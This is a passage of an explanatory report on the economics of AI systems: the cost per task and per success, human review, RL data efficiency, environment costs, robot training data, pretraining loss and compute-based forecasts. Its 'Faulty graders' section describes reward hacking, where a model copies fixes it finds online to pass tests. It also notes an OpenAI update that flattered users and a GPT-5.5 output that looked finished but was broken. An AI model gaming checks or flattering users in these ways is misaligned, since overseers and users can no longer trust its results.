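The price in each row falls from left to right, so a customer who is satisfied with the original capability pays less every year. But a customer who always buys the best model pays $1 in the first year, $5 in the second and $25 in the third.

Record prices can rise while the reply's cost ratio stays steady. If the affordable horizon doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months, it grows 12- to 16-fold in a year, and the cost of a task at the horizon could grow as much without changing the ratio. This explanation does not work for a fixed test such as GPQA-Diamond, whose questions take people no longer than before. There, the extra money buys more correct answers to the same questions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a constant price, scores on this test would have improved only about half as fast. Spending made much less difference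 on the other two benchmarks.

Prices fell fastest for strong models. At the highest level of performance on GPQA-Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 at the lowest. Better software and training methods lowered prices by a factor of about three a year, and cheaper chips and competition between companies accounted for the rest.

Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. Token use fell by a factor of nearly nine, but the total price fell only by a factor of three because each token cost more. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of about five over a full year.

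Epoch AI objects that Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best available at release, so it leaves out this later fall in price. But Epoch AI also gives reasons why prices may fall more slowly in future or in practice. A network probably needs some minimum number of parameters to be a good general agent. Distilled models, which account for part of the savings, tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and fail more easily in unfamiliar situations.

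### Prices in late 2026

Both trends continued in 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by four points on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put its cost at $3.25 per task, compared with $1.78 for Opus 4.8. In July, Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at a 26 percent lower cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). In September, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 and cost 20 percent more. It cost $3.76 per task, and would have cost $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut the price of reusing stored input.

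Long office tasks cost more. The Decoder reported that on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of extended knowledge work, Fable 5 cost $22.30 per task. Opus 5 outperformed it both at its highest effort level, for $17.79 per task, and two levels down, for $10.41.

The price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many output tokens as Fable 5.1 for the same score. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it cut the price from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026). Using 25 percent more tokens would cancel out that cut. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the new model costs $26.54 per Intelligence Index task and takes an average of 45 minutes. The index had changed since September,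 so this does not mean that Fable 5.2 costs seven times as much as its predecessor.

Whether $26.54 is expensive depends on how long a person would take to do the task. It is 22 percent of the price of an hour of the engineer's time, which costs $120, but more than the price of ten minutes, which cost $20. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, say that the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high to be worth paying for many tasks.

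Hourly prices for agents can also differ in whether they count the agent's running time or the time a person would need for the same work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, put the price of GPT-6 Astra at $6 an hour, which covers the tokens one agent writes in an hour of running time, at 33 tokens a second and $50 per million tokens. If in that hour the agent completes work that would take a person four hours, the cost is $1.50 per hour of human work. But Latent Space often had 20 to 50 agents running at once, which would cost $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. The cost compared with a person's then depends on how much useful work all the agents complete together.

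### What failures add to the price

A buyer who needs a finished result also has to pay for the attempts that fail. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success,

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, combines this with an earlier model of Ord's, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each unit of human work in the task. Its chance of success then halves with every additional half-life, just as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

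cost per success = cost per attempt × 2<sup>task length ÷ half-life</sup>

Suppose the half-life is two hours and each attempt costs 3 percent of what a person would charge. The third column of the table shows the cost per success as a share of human cost. The last column shows the same cost if the risk of failure declines as the agent progresses.

| Task length | Chance of success, constant risk | Cost per success, constant risk | Cost per success, declining risk |
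|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 12% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 6.25% | 48% | 19% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 768% | 59% |

If the risk of failure is constant, the agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about ten hours. Halving the price of an attempt extends this limit by one half-life, to about twelve hours, and a tenfold price cut would extend it to about seventeen. Doubling the half-life extends it to about twenty, so for long tasks better reliability helps more than cheaper tokens.

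In Stakenborg's example, the model has a half-life of five hours and the engineer costs $150 an hour. With a small allowance for supervision, the model costs half as much as the engineer on an eight-hour task, 1.4 times as much on a 16-hour task and about 40 times as much on a 40-hour task.

The last column of the table reflects a correction by Gus Hamilton, who found that an agent's risk of failure declines during a task. Ord has called Hamilton's case pretty convincing. In Hamilton's version, the exponent (task length ÷ half-life) is raised to a power κ. The risk is constant if κ is 1, and declines faster the smaller κ is. Estimates for leading models range from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the table uses 0.7. Both versions fit the data about equally well, but their predictions differ greatly for long tasks, where there are few measurements. Even with a declining risk, the agent would cost nearly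 four times as much as a person on a 32-hour task.

Neither version allows for tasks that a model can never do. Suppose a model always completes one task, never completes a second, and completes a third in half of its attempts. One attempt at each gives an average of 1.5 successes, or two attempts per success, as the formula predicts for a 50 percent chance. If the buyer allows up to five attempts at each task, the average rises to about four attempts per success, because the impossible task uses all five. If each attempt costs 3 percent of the human price, each success still costs only about 12 percent, but the buyer must also pay a person the full price for the impossible task.

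### Checkpoints and human review

With checkpoints, the agent does not have to restart the whole task after every mistake. Suppose a team can divide the 16-hour task into eight two-hour stages and test each result automatically. Each stage has a 50 percent chance of success, so it takes two attempts on average. The whole task then costs 6 percent of the human price instead of 768 percent. Stakenborg allows a tenth of an hour of human time for each handover between stages, so the seven handovers add about 4 percentage points.

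This works only if the stages are separable and the tests catch the mistakes. A design error in a program may not show up until the last stage, and the team then has to go back to a much earlier checkpoint. METR chooses tasks that people cannot easily divide into independent pieces, such as debugging a system where each repair reveals another fault.

If no automatic test exists, a person has to check each attempt, and this can cost much more than the model. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt and *v* the cost of checking it, both as shares of the human price, and let *p* be the chance of success:

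cost per success = (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*

For the four-hour task with a constant risk, *c* is 3 percent and *p* is 25 percent. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the cost per success rises from 12 to 92 percent of the human price. Even if the model were free, the cost per success would still be 80 percent.

The buyer can instead let the model try once and have a person do the task if it fails. The average cost is then

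*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)

with the human price as 1. This is cheaper than using only a person if *p* is greater than *c* + *v*, which is 23 percent here. The two-hour task would cost 73 percent of the human price, the four-hour task 98 percent and the eight-hour task 117 percent. METR's overview describes measures of this kind for GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, which include the cost of expert review and of redoing failed tasks.

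A failed attempt may still save time if a person can finish it. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models averaged 65 percent on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. If finishing a task took a person 35 percent of the usual time, checking took 20 percent, and the model cost 3 percent of what the person would normally be paid for the task, the total would be 58 percent of the cost of having the person do it all. The saving would disappear if the person had to spend a long time working out what the model had done. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), neither of these newer models met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, so a person was still needed to check and finish the work.

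Automatic tests make much programming work cheap to check, but other work is harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares AI and human versions of freelance projects. Its researchers built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would, but found that human judges were still necessary. For a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures, which a client would discover only by opening the file.

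## Training on raw data, human supervision and automatic rewards

Tasks that are hard to check are also hard to train a model to do, because reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt. If no program can judge a bathroom design, for example, people have to do it. Pretraining on raw data doesn't require scores, but it gives the developer little control over which skills the model learns. It also takes a vast amount of computation, much of which goes into learning things no user will ask for. Manual supervision trains the specific skill the developer wants, but each new skill requires more labour.

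### From Turing's pupil to InstructGPT

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his pace sixty people would need about fifty years to write it, provided they never had to throw anything away. Turing suggested instead writing a much simpler program, a "child machine", and having a teacher educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

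Language models avoided this problem by learning from unlabelled text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The model learned a great deal, but it did not reliably do what people asked. Given a question, it might write more questions, as if continuing a web page of exam questions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to correct this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three stages:

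1. The model learned to imitate good answers to about 13,000 requests, many of them written by the contractors.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 further requests, and RL adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

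For the largest version, all this training took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Forty people could have such an effect because pretraining had already supplied the grammar, the facts and most of the skills, so they mainly had to show the model which abilities to use.

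Even raw data takes some human effort, because someone has to decide what to include. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined reduction was a factor of about 44. The 2019 collection contained only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later collections draw on the whole web, and their makers filter them with more elaborate methods, such as a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

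Patel and Han used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model and warn that careful data selection may matter less at full size. A large model can absorb low-value text, while strict filtering can leave so little text that the model must train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

### How much a model can learn from each signal

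Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies a calculation much like Turing's to modern systems. An untrained model choosing among 50,000 to 100,000 tokens can learn at most about 16 bits from seeing the right one. Once it has learned how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits.

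He checked this against GPT-4, which he assumes has about a trillion parameters, or 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits of storage, and was trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text. That is 3 bits of storage per token.

In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any signal. If its chance of passing is *p*, the result carries

information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

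bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 90 percent, the result carries 0.47 bits, and at 99 percent only 0.08, because a result that everyone expected teaches little. This makes it particularly slow to turn a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one.

The table uses Ord's rough figures for the length of an attempt. The first RL row is based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on competition math problems. The second is based on METR software tasks that take people about an hour and a half.

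| Training signal | Tokens per signal | Maximum information per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Next token, for most of pretraining | 1 | 3,000,000 bits |
| Pass or fail on a hard mathematics problem | 10,000 | 100 bits |
| Pass or fail on a long software task | 1,000,000 | 1 bit |

A million tokens of ordinary text offer as much information as 3 million attempts at mathematics problems, for which the model would have to write 30 billion tokens. The gap widens as tasks get longer. Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit of information a month.

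Ord gives several reasons not to take the ratio too literally. The figures are upper limits, and a model may fall short of them by different amounts in the two kinds of training. A grader can also give partial marks, which can carry more information than a pass or fail, although a 32-bit score would probably teach a model far less than 32 bits. Some information is also worth far more than the rest, since knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful and knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment almost never is.

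InstructGPT illustrates this last point. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so each ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, and all 33,000 rankings together carry at most about 600,000 bits. By Ord's count, 200,000 tokens of text, about the length of a long novel, contain as much information. The rankings still helped make a small model more useful than a very large one.

Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits how many things RL teaches a model more than how well it teaches them. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they practised, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and the company's Go champion could not have beaten a child at tic-tac-toe. By contrast, pretraining on text covers thousands of subjects the developer never had in mind, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. If Ord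 is right, then as RL makes up more of training, better scores on the subjects developers train for will be weaker evidence of improvement in other subjects.

A little evidence supports this. Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress around the time reasoning models appeared. It found that progress sped up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. RL training had not focused on that kind of set-up, which may explain the result. But this is only one test, and its tight limits may hold models back in other ways.

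### Ten thousand times the training for a hundred times the thinking

RL can raise a model's score by improving its reasoning or by training it to make use of longer reasoning, which takes more computation on every request. Later in 2025, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimated how much computation each kind of improvement takes.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and both cover a hundredfold increase in computation on a logarithmic scale. A hundred times more running compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The second slope is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent by RL alone would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the computation. As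 a formula,

increase in RL compute = (increase in running compute)²

A later OpenAI chart fits this, showing that RL compute grew about 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and its successor o3 while the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent. Comparisons of finished models fit too. Ord assumes o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, and it needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, close to the 3.2-fold reduction the formula gives.

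RL was still a good use of compute, because developers had started with so little of it that they could at first multiply it without adding much to the total. The table shows how total training compute grows as a developer repeatedly multiplies RL compute by ten, with pretraining compute set at 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
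| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each step brings roughly the same benefit as tripling the length of the model's answers. The first step increases training compute by 9 percent, and the last by more than 800 percent. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that gains from RL that need little extra compute would end after another one or two jumps in reasoning ability.

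He also compared RL with pretraining. Earlier studies had found that 100 times more training was worth about 1,000 times more running compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL to match 100 times more pretraining, which was roughly the step between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. No company could afford a millionfold increase once RL already made up half of its training compute.

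Ord linked this poor return to the shortage of information, but one reader noted that a constant inefficiency would shift the curve sideways without making it flatter. Suppose a score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in computation. If RL wastes all but a ten-thousandth of its computation, the developer needs 10,000 times as much to reach any given score, but the next tenfold increase still adds ten points. The curve flattens only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on.

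Ord agreed that his explanation did not quite fit, and they discussed what could make the inefficiency grow. The most likely cause is that answers get longer during training. DeepSeek-R1's grew almost linearly from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 rounds. If answer length is proportional to the number of rounds, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many rounds. That would make the RL curve half as steep as it would be if answers stayed the same length.

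The reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten as pretraining, while Ord's estimate implies three times as many. By the reader's guess, matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, compared with a million times more by Ord's estimate. The difference matters because a growing industry might eventually reach a thousandfold increase.

Epoch AI has further doubts about the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on slopes that Ord read off a handful of points, mostly from one company's charts of mathematics scores. Slopes also depend on the training method. In one study of RL at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO, a common older method. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the training cost. Developers have since improved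 both their methods and their tasks. Epoch AI accepts that, for problems a model can already solve with enough thought, using more compute to run the model is often more efficient than more RL. RL is necessary for problems that the model could not solve however long it thought.

### Paying once or paying every time

To reach a given standard of work, a developer can train a model more and run it for less time, or the reverse. Suppose a developer has pretrained a model, spent $50 million on RL and expects to spend $1 billion running it. By Ord's formula, the running cost falls with the square root of the RL budget.

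| RL | Running the model | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1,000 million | $1,050 million |
| $232 million | $464 million | $696 million |
| $500 million | $316 million | $816 million |
| $5,000 million | $100 million | $5,100 million |

The second row shows the cheapest possible plan. Under Ord's formula, the best RL budget is always half of what the developer will spend on running the model afterwards. With ten times as many users, the best RL budget would be 4.6 times as large, because more users would share the benefit. If newer RL methods give better returns than the formula gives, the best budget would be larger still.

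The same choice arises in pretraining. A common rule is that, for a fixed amount of training compute, about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the best results. Patel and Han report that developers of leading models exceed this ratio by up to 100 times to save compute when running the models. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and so does training one with 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The smaller model will be somewhat less capable, but it needs a tenth of the arithmetic for each token it writes. This also saves some compute during RL, when a model has to write millions of attempts.

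Developers have less choice about how much to train a system when it must respond quickly. An AI research assistant that runs overnight can make up for weaker training by thinking longer, but a self-driving car with a tenth of a second to brake can't, so any skill it needs in that time has to come from training.

### What the tasks cost

RL for general work needs an environment for each kind of job. A typical one is a copy of a spreadsheet program. In it, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region from raw figures, and a grader compares the result with a correct table. Barber and Denain collected information for Epoch AI from 18 people at companies that make such environments or train models in them.

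Most of those who gave a price put it at $200 to $2,000 per task, with a rare $20,000 for very complex software work. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. For 10,000 tasks, that makes

- $2 million to $20 million for the tasks
- $24 million for the computation.

Human work therefore accounts for between 8 and 45 percent of the sum, which excludes the cost of the environments. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the office messaging service, costs about $300,000. One environment for computer use can support hundreds of tasks. If each supports 200, the developer needs 50 of them, which cost $1 million to $15 million in total. A developer who wants to keep competitors from buying the same material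 pays four to five times as much.

These sums are small for a leading developer. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

If a general system needed 10,000 tasks for each of 1,000 occupations to cover all skilled work, the tasks would cost $2 billion to $20 billion and the computation $24 billion. This is an invented example, and the true number depends on how far skills carry over from one job to another. Accountants and engineers both use spreadsheets, so a developer doesn't have to start again for each profession. But one of the founders interviewed said that mathematics tasks, which are among the easiest to make, help less with other skills.

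### Faulty graders

Extra spending increases the number of tasks faster than the number of good ones. The people Barber and Denain interviewed were most concerned about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a program may find the answer online or search the project's files for a later version that already contains the fix.

Suppose the model repairs the program in five attempts out of a hundred and copies the answer in another five. All ten pass the test, so training reinforces copying as much as repairing. If copying also works on many other tasks with the same loophole, as it may, the model will do it more and more. Developers go through many rounds of testing to find such loopholes. Even a grader without loopholes can miss differences in quality, because many different repairs will pass the same tests and some leave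 the program much harder to maintain.

A task also has to be the right difficulty. RL commonly works by comparing several attempts at the same task and favouring the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all of them pass or all of them fail. Several people wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. With a 2 percent chance per attempt, 64 attempts include at least one success about 73 percent of the time, and 128 attempts about 92 percent. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and to find out, a second expert has to try to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer may also drop a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time.

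Poor tasks are expensive even when they are cheap to buy. Imagine that a $200 task is faulty 30 percent of the time and a $1,000 task 5 percent of the time. With $2,400 of computation for each task, faulty or not,

cost per sound task = (price + computation) ÷ share of sound tasks

comes to about $3,710 for the cheap kind and $3,580 for the expensive kind, before counting any bad habits the model has picked up.

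According to one founder, managing experts and controlling the quality of their work is harder than finding them. A manager has to keep contractors motivated at repetitive work and make sure they don't hand it to a language model. Someone who understands the subject also has to verify each task. Hiring more contractors creates more work to check, so a company with plenty of applicants can still be unable to deliver more tasks that meet its customers' standards.

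### Getting by with less human work

A developer can have a model judge answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles and a model uses them to decide which of two answers is less harmful. The developer then trains a reward model on these decisions. In a 2023 experiment on summarising text, Lee and colleagues at Google found that people preferred summaries from a model trained with AI feedback to those from an ordinary fine-tuned model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained with human feedback.

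However, the judging model passes on its biases to the model being trained. If it rates long, confident answers highly, the other model learns to write them. AI feedback works best for tasks such as summarising, where judging an answer is much easier than producing one. It can't train a model to make correct medical diagnoses if the judging model can't tell whether a diagnosis is right.

Distillation also reduces the need for human examples, but only once a stronger model exists, so it makes a skill easier to pass on but not easier to teach the first time. In a related method, Barber and Denain report, developers save a model's successful attempts at a task and train on them as if a person had written them. This method needs only one good example, while RL needs several attempts of different quality and a reliable grader. However, a model trained this way only learns to repeat what it has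 managed at least once.

Models can also write the tasks. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 produce about 52,000 more instructions. Only 54 percent of the sample they inspected had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. In programming, software can remove a function from a working program and have the model restore it, using the program's existing tests to grade the result. Such methods yield the most tasks in areas that were already easy to check, and they help little with jobs like negotiating a lease, for which no test exists.

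The remaining source of feedback is the model's use in real work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model behind its suggestions on whether programmers accept them. It reported in 2025 that a new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. The company pays nobody to label the examples, but customers have to put up with the mistakes, and what users like is not always good for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said that a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Programmers also accept or reject a line of code within seconds, whereas the outcome of a building project or a course of treatment takes months, and then it is hard to tell which decision was responsible.

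### Teaching robots by demonstration and by video

Language models started with the enormous stock of text on the web, but the web has almost no records of the commands that make a robot arm fold a shirt. Developers usually collect this data by having a person steer the robot by remote control while software records the camera images and the movements. Physical Intelligence, an American company, used about 10,000 hours of such data to train π0, a robot-control network it introduced in 2024. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time, so 10,000 hours would take one person five years of full-time work, not counting the time to reset the objects.

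Video is far more plentiful, and a network can learn from it how cups tip over and how cloth folds. But a video doesn't contain the commands for the robot's motors or the force of a grip, and a human hand differs from a robot's. Developers therefore add a smaller amount of robot data to connect what the network learned from video to what the robot can do. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. But it needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, because it predicted the results of hundreds of possible movements before choosing one.

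In 2026, researchers at Nvidia reported faster results with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter network built from a video generator. It predicts upcoming images and the robot's movements together. After training on about 500 hours of remote-controlled robot work, it performed more than twice as well as leading conventional robot-control networks on new tasks and in new surroundings. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots doing the unfamiliar tasks, without any motor commands, improved its performance on them by more than 40 percent. After a great deal of engineering, it could choose new movements seven times a second.

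*EgoScale* (2026), also from Nvidia and its partners, used video from cameras worn by people, along with estimates of their hand movements. Pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of this video raised the average success rate of a robot with a many-jointed hand by 54 percent compared with no pretraining on it. People still had to do the filmed work, but they could do it at their normal speed and without a robot. All three projects still needed some demonstrations on a robot, though video reduces the hours of demonstration required and helps most with new objects and situations. Demonstrations remain the more direct way to teach precise movements, such as inserting a plug, where the outcome depends on forces that a camera does not record.

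### Had pretraining stalled?

Ord's pessimism about RL matters more because he thought in 2025 that progress through pretraining had stalled. OpenAI had increased pretraining compute by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but only by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. That left longer answers, which raise the cost of every request, as the main way to turn more computation into better results.

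A year later, OpenAI's chief scientist released data that can test this view. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct next token and calculates

loss = average of −ln(probability)

A model that always gives the right token a 50 percent probability has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of zero. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own projects that it had excluded from their training data.

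In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rises by about 2 percent a year at the earlier rate and by about 17 percent a year at the later one.

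For OpenAI, Ord was largely right about the past but wrong about what would follow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. Raschka denies that pretraining ever reached a plateau. A flat loss can hide progress, since a developer may use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model. Raschka wants to see the losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI did not publish the compute figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

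The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change: OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and expand into plenty of unused computing capacity. If gw is right, the stall came from one company's engineering trouble and not a limit of the method, but part of the new speed is catching up and may not last. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, and it also falls over time.

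The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the figures don't correct for this, the change would distort the comparison, possibly in the flat early part of the curve. It would not explain a steep fall among models released in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

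Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do, because it leaves out everything the model learns afterward. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from RL. In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall much faster while two broad indices of capability stayed on their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain the mismatch.

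Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. That is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of how much compute RL needs, unless RL has become much more efficient since o3. AI research also suits RL because a program can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. Nobody yet knows how to write the graders that RL would need for nursing or teaching.

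## Forecasts based on the computing a human-level system needs

For decades, forecasters have tried to work out when human-level AI will arrive from the computing power it would need. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human-level system requires.
2. Project how much computation a developer will be able to afford in each future year.
3. Find the year in which developers can first afford what the system requires.

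The method treats computation as the main obstacle. It assumes that researchers will have suitable software and training data by the time they can afford the hardware, or soon afterwards.

### Machines as fast as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. Moravec published this estimate in 1998 and expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Ten years earlier, in the book *Mind Children*, he had estimated 10<sup>13</sup> and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would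 match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020, and a computer to pass for a person in conversation by 2029. He allowed the years in between for developing the software, which he thought would come from studying the brain in detail.

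Supercomputers passed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in 2005, but none could hold a conversation. Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. In 2023 an Nvidia H100 chip, which does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, cost $30,000 to $40,000, so $1,000 bought less than a three-hundredth of his target.

Both men estimated the computing needed to run a mind but left out the computing needed to train it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, considers this one of Moravec's mistakes, according to *Bio Anchors*, a collection of passages by the blogger Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky distrusts all forecasts of this kind, and he predicted that estimates inspired by biology would keep placing human-level AI thirty years away until shortly before it arrived.

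### How much computing a brain does

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One counts the brain's cells and connections. Another, like Moravec's, compares part of the brain with a program that does the same job. A third starts from the energy the brain uses, and a fourth from the amount of information that passes between its cells.

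The easiest estimate to follow counts the brain's connections. The brain has up to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, and each passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one FLOP, the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought this rate would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, but his methods allowed for much higher figures.

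Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimate the brain's computing power at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>. They argue that a nerve cell computes constantly to decide whether to fire, and since it could fire about 100 times a second, they multiply the count by 100. They multiply by another 1,000 because real nerve cells are more complicated than artificial ones. In one experiment, researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons, with hundreds of thousands of parameters, to reproduce the behaviour of a single brain cell.

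Even if these corrections are right about what it takes to simulate a brain, doing the brain's work could take much less computing. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, points out that a laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. The experiment also shows that 1,000 artificial neurons are enough, but it doesn't rule out a simpler model. In 2023, Spieler and colleagues reproduced the same kind of cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters.

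The table shows what it would cost to run a system at each estimated speed, using Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 price of $2.50 an hour for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | $0.025 |
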